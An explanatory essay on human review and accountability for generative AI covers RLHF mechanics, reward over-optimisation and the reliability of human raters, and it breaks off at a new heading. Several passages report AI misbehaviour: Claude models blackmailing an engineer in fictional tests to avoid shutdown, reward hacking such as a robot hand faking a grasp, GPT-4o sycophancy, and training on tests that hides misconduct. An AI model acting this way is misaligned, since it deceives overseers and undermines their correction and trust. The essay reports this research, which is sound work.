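# Human review and feedback in generative AI, and who answers for the output

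## What human-in-the-loop means and what accountability requires

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Its developers rely on human judgement while they build it, and they tell users to check what it produces. Both practices are commonly called "human-in-the-loop", which means that a person's judgement enters the training, release or use of an AI system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where a person stands by to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where a person's responses are used for further training. Someone who calls for "a human in the loop" may mean any of these, and they require different people with different powers.

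### Why the output needs correction

The language models behind chatbots generate text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns each possible next token xₜ a probability given the tokens before it, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The calculation does not check whether the finished sentence is true.

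*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model returns something even when it lacks the knowledge the question requires. Models do sometimes hedge or decline, and error rates fall from release to release, but confident wording remains a poor guide to whether a claim has any support. The review also reports a mathematical result: a model whose probabilities match its training data must make false statements at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear only once in that data. Developers can train a model away from that state, so the result does not predict how a particular product will perform, but it is a reason to plan for errors instead of waiting for them to disappear.

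### Where people intervene

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on an airline's website whether they can fly now and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot replies that they can claim the refund within 90 days, but the airline requires customers to apply before they travel.

People influenced that reply long before the airline bought the model. During training, the developer collected judgements from raters, who assess model outputs to help train or evaluate the model. A rater might have seen two replies to a question about refunds, one giving a clear procedure and a deadline, the other advising the customer to consult the fare rules. Without this airline's rules, the rater can judge clarity and politeness but not accuracy, and may well prefer the reply that sounds helpful. That preference goes into a reward model, a second model that learns from such choices to score any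 answer, so it affects how the chatbot writes in general but does not verify what it says about this airline's fares.

Testing before release brings in people who know more. An airline employee with the fare rules can write a few hundred questions with known answers and count how many the chatbot gets right. This person can catch the error if somebody thought of the question. Writing about AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every way a deliberately flexible system might fail. Test results also become outdated because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues note, developers change models after release and their business customers change the documents and instructions around them. The system that someone tested may not be the one running a week later.

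A reviewer, who checks a particular output before anyone uses or publishes it, has the last chance to intervene. An employee who compared the draft reply with the fare rules would probably spot the mistake in under a minute. But a live chatbot answers in seconds, usually without an employee checking the reply first. The customer would then have to suspect the reply, find another page on the same website and decide which to believe. Mitchell and colleagues see this pattern across the industry, where companies tell users to double-check but the means of doing so are "virtually absent".

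An organisation can let software choose which AI answers a person reviews. In a worked example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a program compares a clinical answer with a medical guideline and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. This is below the hospital's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrong answers skip review and how many sound ones take up a reviewer's time. In their view, somebody should justify that choice on the record.

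*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts such arrangements by how closely a person is involved in each decision. A person "in the loop" approves every decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. At the airline, these would be an employee who approves every reply, a supervisor who watches live chats, and a manager who reads the monthly complaint figures. The employee starts approving replies without checking them when the volume rises, the supervisor's attention drifts, and the manager learns about the misled customer after the flight.

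*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, makes a harsher criticism. It argues that general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so an organisation saves labour only to the extent that its people check less. This argument is strongest where checking means redoing the work, as with the summary of a long case file, and weaker where the right answer is short and easy to look up. The refund reply is easy to check, but the number of such replies makes it hard to check them all.

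### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that outsiders can learn how a system produced an output and who reviewed and approved it. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain the output to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The second definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes a relationship between an "actor", who must explain and justify their conduct, and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum need not punish anyone, but the actor must face the possibility of consequences. Without that possibility, Bovens sees only a "non-committal provision of information".

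Transparency and accountability can exist separately. A developer could publish a long and honest document on how it recruits raters and how often its model errs, and a misled customer could read all of it without finding anyone obliged to reply. The opposite happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal behind the refund example. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, but the tribunal still ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. How the chatbot worked did not matter, because the airline was responsible for its own website and the customer had kept a screenshot.

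That independence is limited. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) say that transparency is necessary to identify who is responsible for a harm. The customer did not need it because the airline was easy to identify. A claim against the developer, or an inquiry into what the raters had approved, would have needed far more disclosure.

Accountability in this sense has four parts, and the refund dispute had all of them. The airline was the responsible party. The standard was that a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. The record was the screenshot, without which the case would have depended on the customer's word. The tribunal could impose consequences. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, particularly emphasizes records and argues that they should cover how people built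 a system as well as how it operated. The screenshot covered only the operation, and the tribunal's decision contains nothing on whether anyone had ever tested the chatbot's answers about fares.

### The chain of actors

Many people and firms can be involved in one reply. The rater often works for a labelling contractor, which recruits and manages raters for a developer. The developer trains the model and makes it available. EU law calls the organisation that supplies an AI system a provider. The deployer, here the airline, uses the model in its own service. The user types the question and reads the reply. If the output is intended for publication, a publisher decides whether to print it.

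Developers, deployers and users each know only part of how an output came about. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users may know nothing of the failures that others found further up the supply chain. Contracts also limit what each actor can see, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond an actor's own contractual partners, past which it sees little. An airline that deals only with the developer would struggle to find out what instructions the raters had. Even full access might not be enough. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that once one firm has adapted another's model, nobody can cleanly separate whose work caused which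 behaviour.

Before this difficulty arose in computing, Thompson (1980) described it in political theory as the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he argues that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejects the usual solutions, which assign responsibility according to hierarchy or to the collective, and instead asks whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

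*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it works for one person it works for all the others, and then no one is responsible. Suppose two airline managers sign off the chatbot's release, and either signature would have sufficed. Neither signature was strictly necessary, but on Thompson's test each still counts as a cause because it would have been necessary had the other been missing. For large organisations, the essay also recommends naming in advance the people who must oversee the structure and correct it, and making sure they are independent and well informed. Those two requirements are in tension, since the best-informed people are usually insiders.

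The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in a 1996 essay that Cooper and colleagues revisit. After a mishap with many contributors "it may not be obvious who is to blame", Nissenbaum wrote, because the most visible cause is often not where the decision was made. With the refund, the visible cause is a sentence on a screen. Blame is even harder to trace in modern systems because they incorporate ready-made models that are already the product of many hands, though Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms as a technical problem that people can solve. Nissenbaum also distrusted the word "bug", which presents an error as a natural hazard. It is easy to excuse a statistical model's errors in the same way, by saying that all chatbots make mistakes, which is true but leaves the customer out of pocket.

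An organisation can be clearly responsible for a failure even when so many people contributed that no individual can be singled out. Kroll recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a software failure 37 seconds after launch set off a chain of errors that destroyed about $370 million of equipment. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault. The inquiry spread responsibility across these functions, and no individual or team bore it directly. Yet nobody doubted that the European Space Agency was responsible, and the agency could change how its engineers worked.

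### When the nearest person takes the blame

A person who had little control can also get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, though, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish grants that the operators made errors, but the early coverage mostly passed over the design of the room and the managers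 who had tolerated faulty equipment for weeks. US aviation regulations create a similar mismatch between responsibility and control by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

Not every automated system produces this effect. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and it was investigated for months before it made headlines. Elish's argument also covers only public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Applying it to generative AI is an analogy, but a close one for an employee who must approve hundreds of chatbot replies a day and puts their name to each.

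Official guidance can call for human review without fully defining the reviewer's role. *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, published on Digital.govt.nz for New Zealand government agencies, opens with the rule "Humans must be involved when using GenAI". It says staff should check that outputs are truthful, non-harmful, factual, lawful and non-discriminatory. In its example, an official uses AI to summarise a long public document for a website, tells a manager, and asks a colleague to review the summary. The official publishes it only after double-checking that it is accurate and culturally appropriate and that no key context is missing. This is a demanding standard, and the guidance also tells agencies to set up auditing processes. But the example doesn't set aside time for the colleague's review, establish who decides if the two disagree, or include a record of the check. Chaturvedi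 and colleagues found the same gap in the research literature, which regularly invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

Three questions apply whenever people rate or review AI output. What could those people judge, given what they knew and the time they had? Did their judgement change the model, the decision to release it, or only the text in front of them? Who had to answer for the output, and based on what record?

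## How InstructGPT turned human rankings into training

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI trained on the judgements of about 40 paid raters and described in March 2022. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model learned from human judgements. Researchers had already used it on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to almost anything a customer might type. The models are long obsolete, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes their three training stages as the typical pipeline for alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers, its users or the people affected intend or would accept.

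OpenAI wanted to fix a weakness in GPT-3, its 2020 model, which had been trained to predict the next token on web pages, not to follow instructions. When the researchers gave it a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the difference, but their wider tests also found that InstructGPT was better at following instructions.

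### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

Training started with demonstrations, in which a rater read a prompt (the text a user gives a model) and wrote the answer a good assistant would give. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Raters also wrote most of the prompts, because customers had rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The answers were short, and half of those to rater-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

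Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the next stage, the raters therefore ranked answers that a model had generated, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, including ties. OpenAI dropped the ties and used the remaining comparisons to train the reward model.

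In the final stage, the language model wrote an answer to a customer's prompt, and the reward model, rather than a person, scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds.

| Stage | Training prompts | From raters | From customers | What the raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
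| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to imitate |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | An order of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The raters worked from written instructions that asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. When these aims conflicted, OpenAI had the raters put helpfulness to the user first while they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the evaluation used this order because it reflected what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a helpful answer could beat a more accurate one. The raters also couldn't see the setting in which a customer would use an answer, and OpenAI generally told them to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge.

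### How a ranking becomes a score

To get from comparisons to numbers, the reward model relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the clear, confident refund reply in the airline example scores 1.5 and the cautious one scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that raters will choose the confident reply 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

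During training, the reward model starts with poor scores and improves them pair by pair. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the confident reply and the model scores it 1 point higher than the cautious one, the penalty is 0.31. If the model scores the cautious reply 1 point higher, the penalty is 1.31, and the training algorithm shifts the scores towards the rater's choice. OpenAI processed all the pairs from one prompt together because treating them as separate examples made the reward model overfit, which means it learned those pairs too closely to predict new ones well.

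This calculation uses only the difference between scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as 1.5 and 0.5. OpenAI set the average score of the raters' own demonstrations to 0, a convenient but arbitrary choice. A score of 1.5 therefore does not measure accuracy, and no threshold on the scale separates true answers from false ones.

Individual raters also disagreed. On average, two training raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and two raters from a separate group that produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. These figures resemble the 73% in the worked example only by coincidence. Two people who each independently pick the confident reply with probability 0.73 will agree only about 61%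 of the time, since 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61.

To limit costs, OpenAI had just one person rate most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where people differed. It had also selected the training raters partly for how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Even when raters agree on one occasion, that doesn't show whether they would give the same ratings again.

The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. In a test that divided the raters into five groups, reward models trained on four groups correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices in the group left out, against 72.4% for the groups that had supplied the training data. About three in ten predictions were therefore wrong before anyone began training the language model to maximise the scores.

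### The training objective

Reinforcement learning then looks for a model that earns high scores without moving too far from where it began. The quantity that it maximises is

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model, which has learned only from demonstrations. The first term, E[r(x, y)], is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers over all the prompts in the training set. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over π's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3.

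The number β is the optimisation strength. The tenfold increase lowers the reward by 2.3 points when β = 1 and by 0.23 when β = 10, so a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the weight on the penalty itself, which they set to 0.02. This is a light penalty, equivalent to β = 50 here. They also mixed in some ordinary text prediction during this stage, because without it the models did worse on several standard tests of reading and translation.

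The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)), which is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula to simulate training. If the starting model is equally likely to give either refund reply and the confident one scores a point higher, the trained model gives the confident reply 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 5. The higher β makes the model almost certain to give the reply that raters moderately preferred, without adding any information about the fare rules.

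Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The method's KL divergence from the starting model depends only on N, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates it as log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The method is easy to run but expensive, since the developer pays for N answers each time and discards all but one.

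Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal model gives an answer's score as (1/β) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. This gives a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which a developer can fit directly to the comparisons. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. People still choose between pairs of answers.

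### What the raters preferred, and whose preferences they were

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%, give or take 4 points. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model that was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT also beat a model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time, and this comparison best isolates the effect of the rankings. The largest model's reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, which helps explain why other developers copied the method.

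InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 unevenly. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, it added invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respect, but more when a prompt asked for toxic outputs, and it was no less biased on two standard tests. It also hedged and accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered the theories of unnamed experts and concluded that the matter was up to each individual. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions to raters to reward humility about what one knows. They attribute the acceptance of false premises to how few training prompts contained any.

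OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had learned only to please the 40 people whose feedback trained it. The separate group of raters compared the models on prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original 40. This is good evidence that the model's appeal extended beyond the people who trained it, but the new raters came from the same two suppliers, Upwork and Scale AI, so the test could not show what a broader public would prefer.

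Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, not with "human values" in general. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers' own preferences also shaped the result, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers influenced it through the prompts they sent, and OpenAI had chosen them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. People who might be affected by the model but were not customers had no part in the process.

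The raters, researchers and customers could also want different things. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" notes that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and it says one system probably could never satisfy everyone. Its account is more transparent than most, though it leaves out much about the raters' working conditions. It does not create accountability in Bovens's sense, because no rater, researcher or customer had to justify a particular ranking to anyone with the power to impose consequences.

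### Over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates what raters would choose, so optimising hard against it turns up answers that it scores too highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to track levels off or falls.

Measuring this with people would have required an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used a reward model in their place. They took the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as stand-ins for the imperfect reward models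 that developers have in practice. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-N selection followed the formula d(a − b·d), where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. This gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b·log d), which declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

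They attribute some of the loss to selection on noise. If a score is true quality plus independent random error, and the two vary equally, only half of an apparent gain is real. But true quality would still rise with the score under that assumption, only more slowly, so noise cannot explain the fall. They attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the raters' comparisons, the reward model would learn to favour length. Reinforcement learning would then produce answers far longer than any the raters saw, at lengths where more words no longer help. The researchers had seen InstructGPT-style models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

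Bigger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that periodically collecting new ratings of the model's current answers should postpone the decline, but they did not test this.

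DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when judgments by GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

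More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how much additional ratings can achieve by repeating the experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-N selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40%. The measurements can hardly distinguish this curve from a plain logarithm, which fits almost as well for the smallest reward model, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

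They also derive a limit on the achievable gain, proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so once K exceeds log M, pushing the model further towards high scores brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. A developer who wants to go further has to collect far more comparisons first. The proof assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and the experiments used no human raters, so developers can use the rule as a guide to how the limit scales, but not as a setting to copy.

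Both experiments leave out another source of error, the human rater, because they use a gold model that is right by definition. Human raters can misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The raters were sincere, and a perfect reward model would have reproduced their mistake. User approval can go wrong in a similar way, as when a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

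### Why a higher average guarantees nothing about one answer

When RLHF works, it raises the average score of a model's answers, as measured by a score learned from particular raters on particular prompts. The reliance on those raters and prompts is a limitation, and so is the use of an average, which can rise while some answers get worse. Suppose training raises the score by one point on 90 refund replies out of 100 and lowers it by two points on the other ten. The average goes up by 0.7, which the developer can reasonably see as an improvement, but ten customers receive worse advice than before.

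The prompts matter as much as the average. OpenAI collected them from its early customers. More than 96% of the prompts were in English, and none included an airline's fare rules. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its training, so some of what it learned carried over. But a model can follow instructions on a new subject without having the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

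Ordinary training records also do not let an investigator trace a bad sentence back to the rater whose choice made it more likely. Each ranking altered the reward model slightly, training against the reward model adjusted billions of parameters over 256,000 rounds, and those parameters produce every answer. Even a full archive of rankings would have shown the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* only that somebody once preferred one reply to another on a different subject.

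### From ranking answers to writing the standard

Developers still use human comparisons, but much of the human work has shifted towards defining a good answer in advance. Liu and colleagues list two such methods among the extensions of RLHF. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares answers in place of human raters, often against principles that people have written. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. Scoring rubrics fall between the two. A person writes a list of criteria with points attached, and an AI model marks each answer against it.

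For the refund reply, a rubric might award two points for stating that customers must apply before they travel, one point for linking to the fare rules, and none to any reply that promises a refund after travel. This is better than asking a stranger which reply sounds better, because someone who knows the rules has written them into a standard that applies to thousands of answers and that others can read and object to. But a mistake in the rubric will also affect thousands of answers, and the AI marker can misread the rubric. Programs that check results avoid the marker's errors, but they work only where software can recognise a correct result, which is much easier for a sum than for advice to someone recently bereaved.

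*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the change in detail. The researchers set out to correct a fault that the company had found in Claude 4, its 2025 generation. In fictional test scenarios, models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trace this mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct was ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, none of which involved tool use. This training had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models.

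As a direct remedy, the researchers generated scenarios similar to the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misconduct, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. The result was even worse when they selected the transcripts using the reward model from Anthropic's own RLHF. They believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in such situations. Gao and colleagues described the same difficulty, which arises when a reward model scores material unlike the comparisons it learned from.

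Training on examples that included reasons for good conduct made more difference than training on good conduct alone. The researchers added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical obligations while it wrote the sample responses, then removed those instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. They then matched that result using 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, with examples that did not resemble the tests at all. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why.

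People did very little of the writing. Claude drafted the users' dilemmas, reviewed the drafts, answered them, and rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution at hand. That last step was essential, because without it the misconduct rate was 19%. In the InstructGPT project, raters had written the example answers and ranked the alternatives. Here people wrote the constitution, designed the procedure and chose the tests, while Claude produced and corrected the examples. This makes it easier to tell who is responsible for the standard, since Anthropic wrote the constitution and outsiders can read it, but harder to tell who is responsible for a particular example, which no person may ever have read.

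Anthropic has since automated some of the research as well. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It improved results on the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. People still decide what counts as a failure when they build the benchmarks, so a fault that no benchmark measures can go unnoticed.

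Kutasov and colleagues also found that a good benchmark result is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The researchers conclude that training on the test is risky because it hides a problem without removing much of it. They say that even with the newer methods, they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

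Colleagues at the same company are more pessimistic about the general pattern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside models, adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were looking for exceptions to the pattern and found some. But a deployer cannot easily tell whether its own use of a model falls within the contexts that the training reached. An airline, for example, would have to compare the model's replies with its fare rules.

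## Two experiments on the reliability of human ratings

Rankings, rubrics and benchmarks start from somebody's judgement that one answer is better than another. Developers treat that judgement as a measurement, which assumes that the same person would give it again and that another qualified person would give a similar one. Two experiments published in 2026 cast doubt on these assumptions. In one, a website told paid raters that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, to see whether they would notice. In the other, three psychiatrists scored the same chatbot answers using the same rubric.

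### Raters who defended the answer they had rejected

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) summarises the original 2005 study of choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down.

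In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the trick to test how people rate AI answers. Wu hired 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. Participants saw the two answers side by side and picked the better one. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify it. Four of these ten pages showed the answer they had rejected. The pages had no A or B label and did not show the other answer.

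That made 200 swaps, and participants objected to 18 of them, leaving 91% undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected at all.

One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose the one that traced the name to Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant defended this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the line about brightness.

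Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons by the answer they matched. The Lucifer case was not typical, as the reasons matched the substituted answer in only 21% of the swaps. In 34.5%, they matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the participant had not objected to the swap. In another 35.5%, reasons such as "Good response. I like it" were too vague to match either answer.

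### Why a missed swap does not make the choice arbitrary

The 91% figure measures what people notice and say after a swap. It is not an error rate for training labels, because Wu recorded each choice before making the swap and ordinary rating websites do not swap answers. Someone who overlooks a swap may still have had good reasons for the original choice, and the people whose reasons matched their first choice evidently remembered something about it.

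They may also notice more than they say. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments that used pictures and measured the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise. Participants objected to somewhat more than half of the swaps as they happened. When they were later told about the swaps and asked which pictures had changed, they identified about 65% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures whether or not they objected. Most of those who never objected said they had taken the swaps for part of the experiment, while others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

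The result depended heavily on the material. Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 29% of those involving black-and-white faces. Two unfamiliar paragraphs from a chatbot may be more like the faces, which are hard to remember. Asking people questions also helps them notice swaps. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 participants in Singapore objected immediately to 16.9% of swaps, but three-quarters of the participants had reported at least one by the time the researchers finished asking about problems. When Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, an interviewer helped participants relive some of their choices in detail before they saw the photograph again, and they caught 80% of the swaps in those choices.

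Wu argues that silent detection makes no difference to a developer, because a rating platform stores the label and not the rater's private doubts. That would be a good reply if platforms swapped raters' answers. But silent detection is evidence that the raters had a preference in the first place.

A less dramatic but more worrying result for developers is that the participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original raters about 63% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, since HH-RLHF covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Wu simply asked for the better answer. Disagreement between two people also does not show that either would change their mind. Testing that would require giving the same person the same pair of answers twice, which the paper leaves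 for future work.

The study has other limits. It used 50 people from one platform and one collection of answers. Unlike ordinary raters, the participants had to write justifications. They saw only one answer while writing, whereas professional platforms often keep both answers on screen.

### How damaged labels pass a standard test

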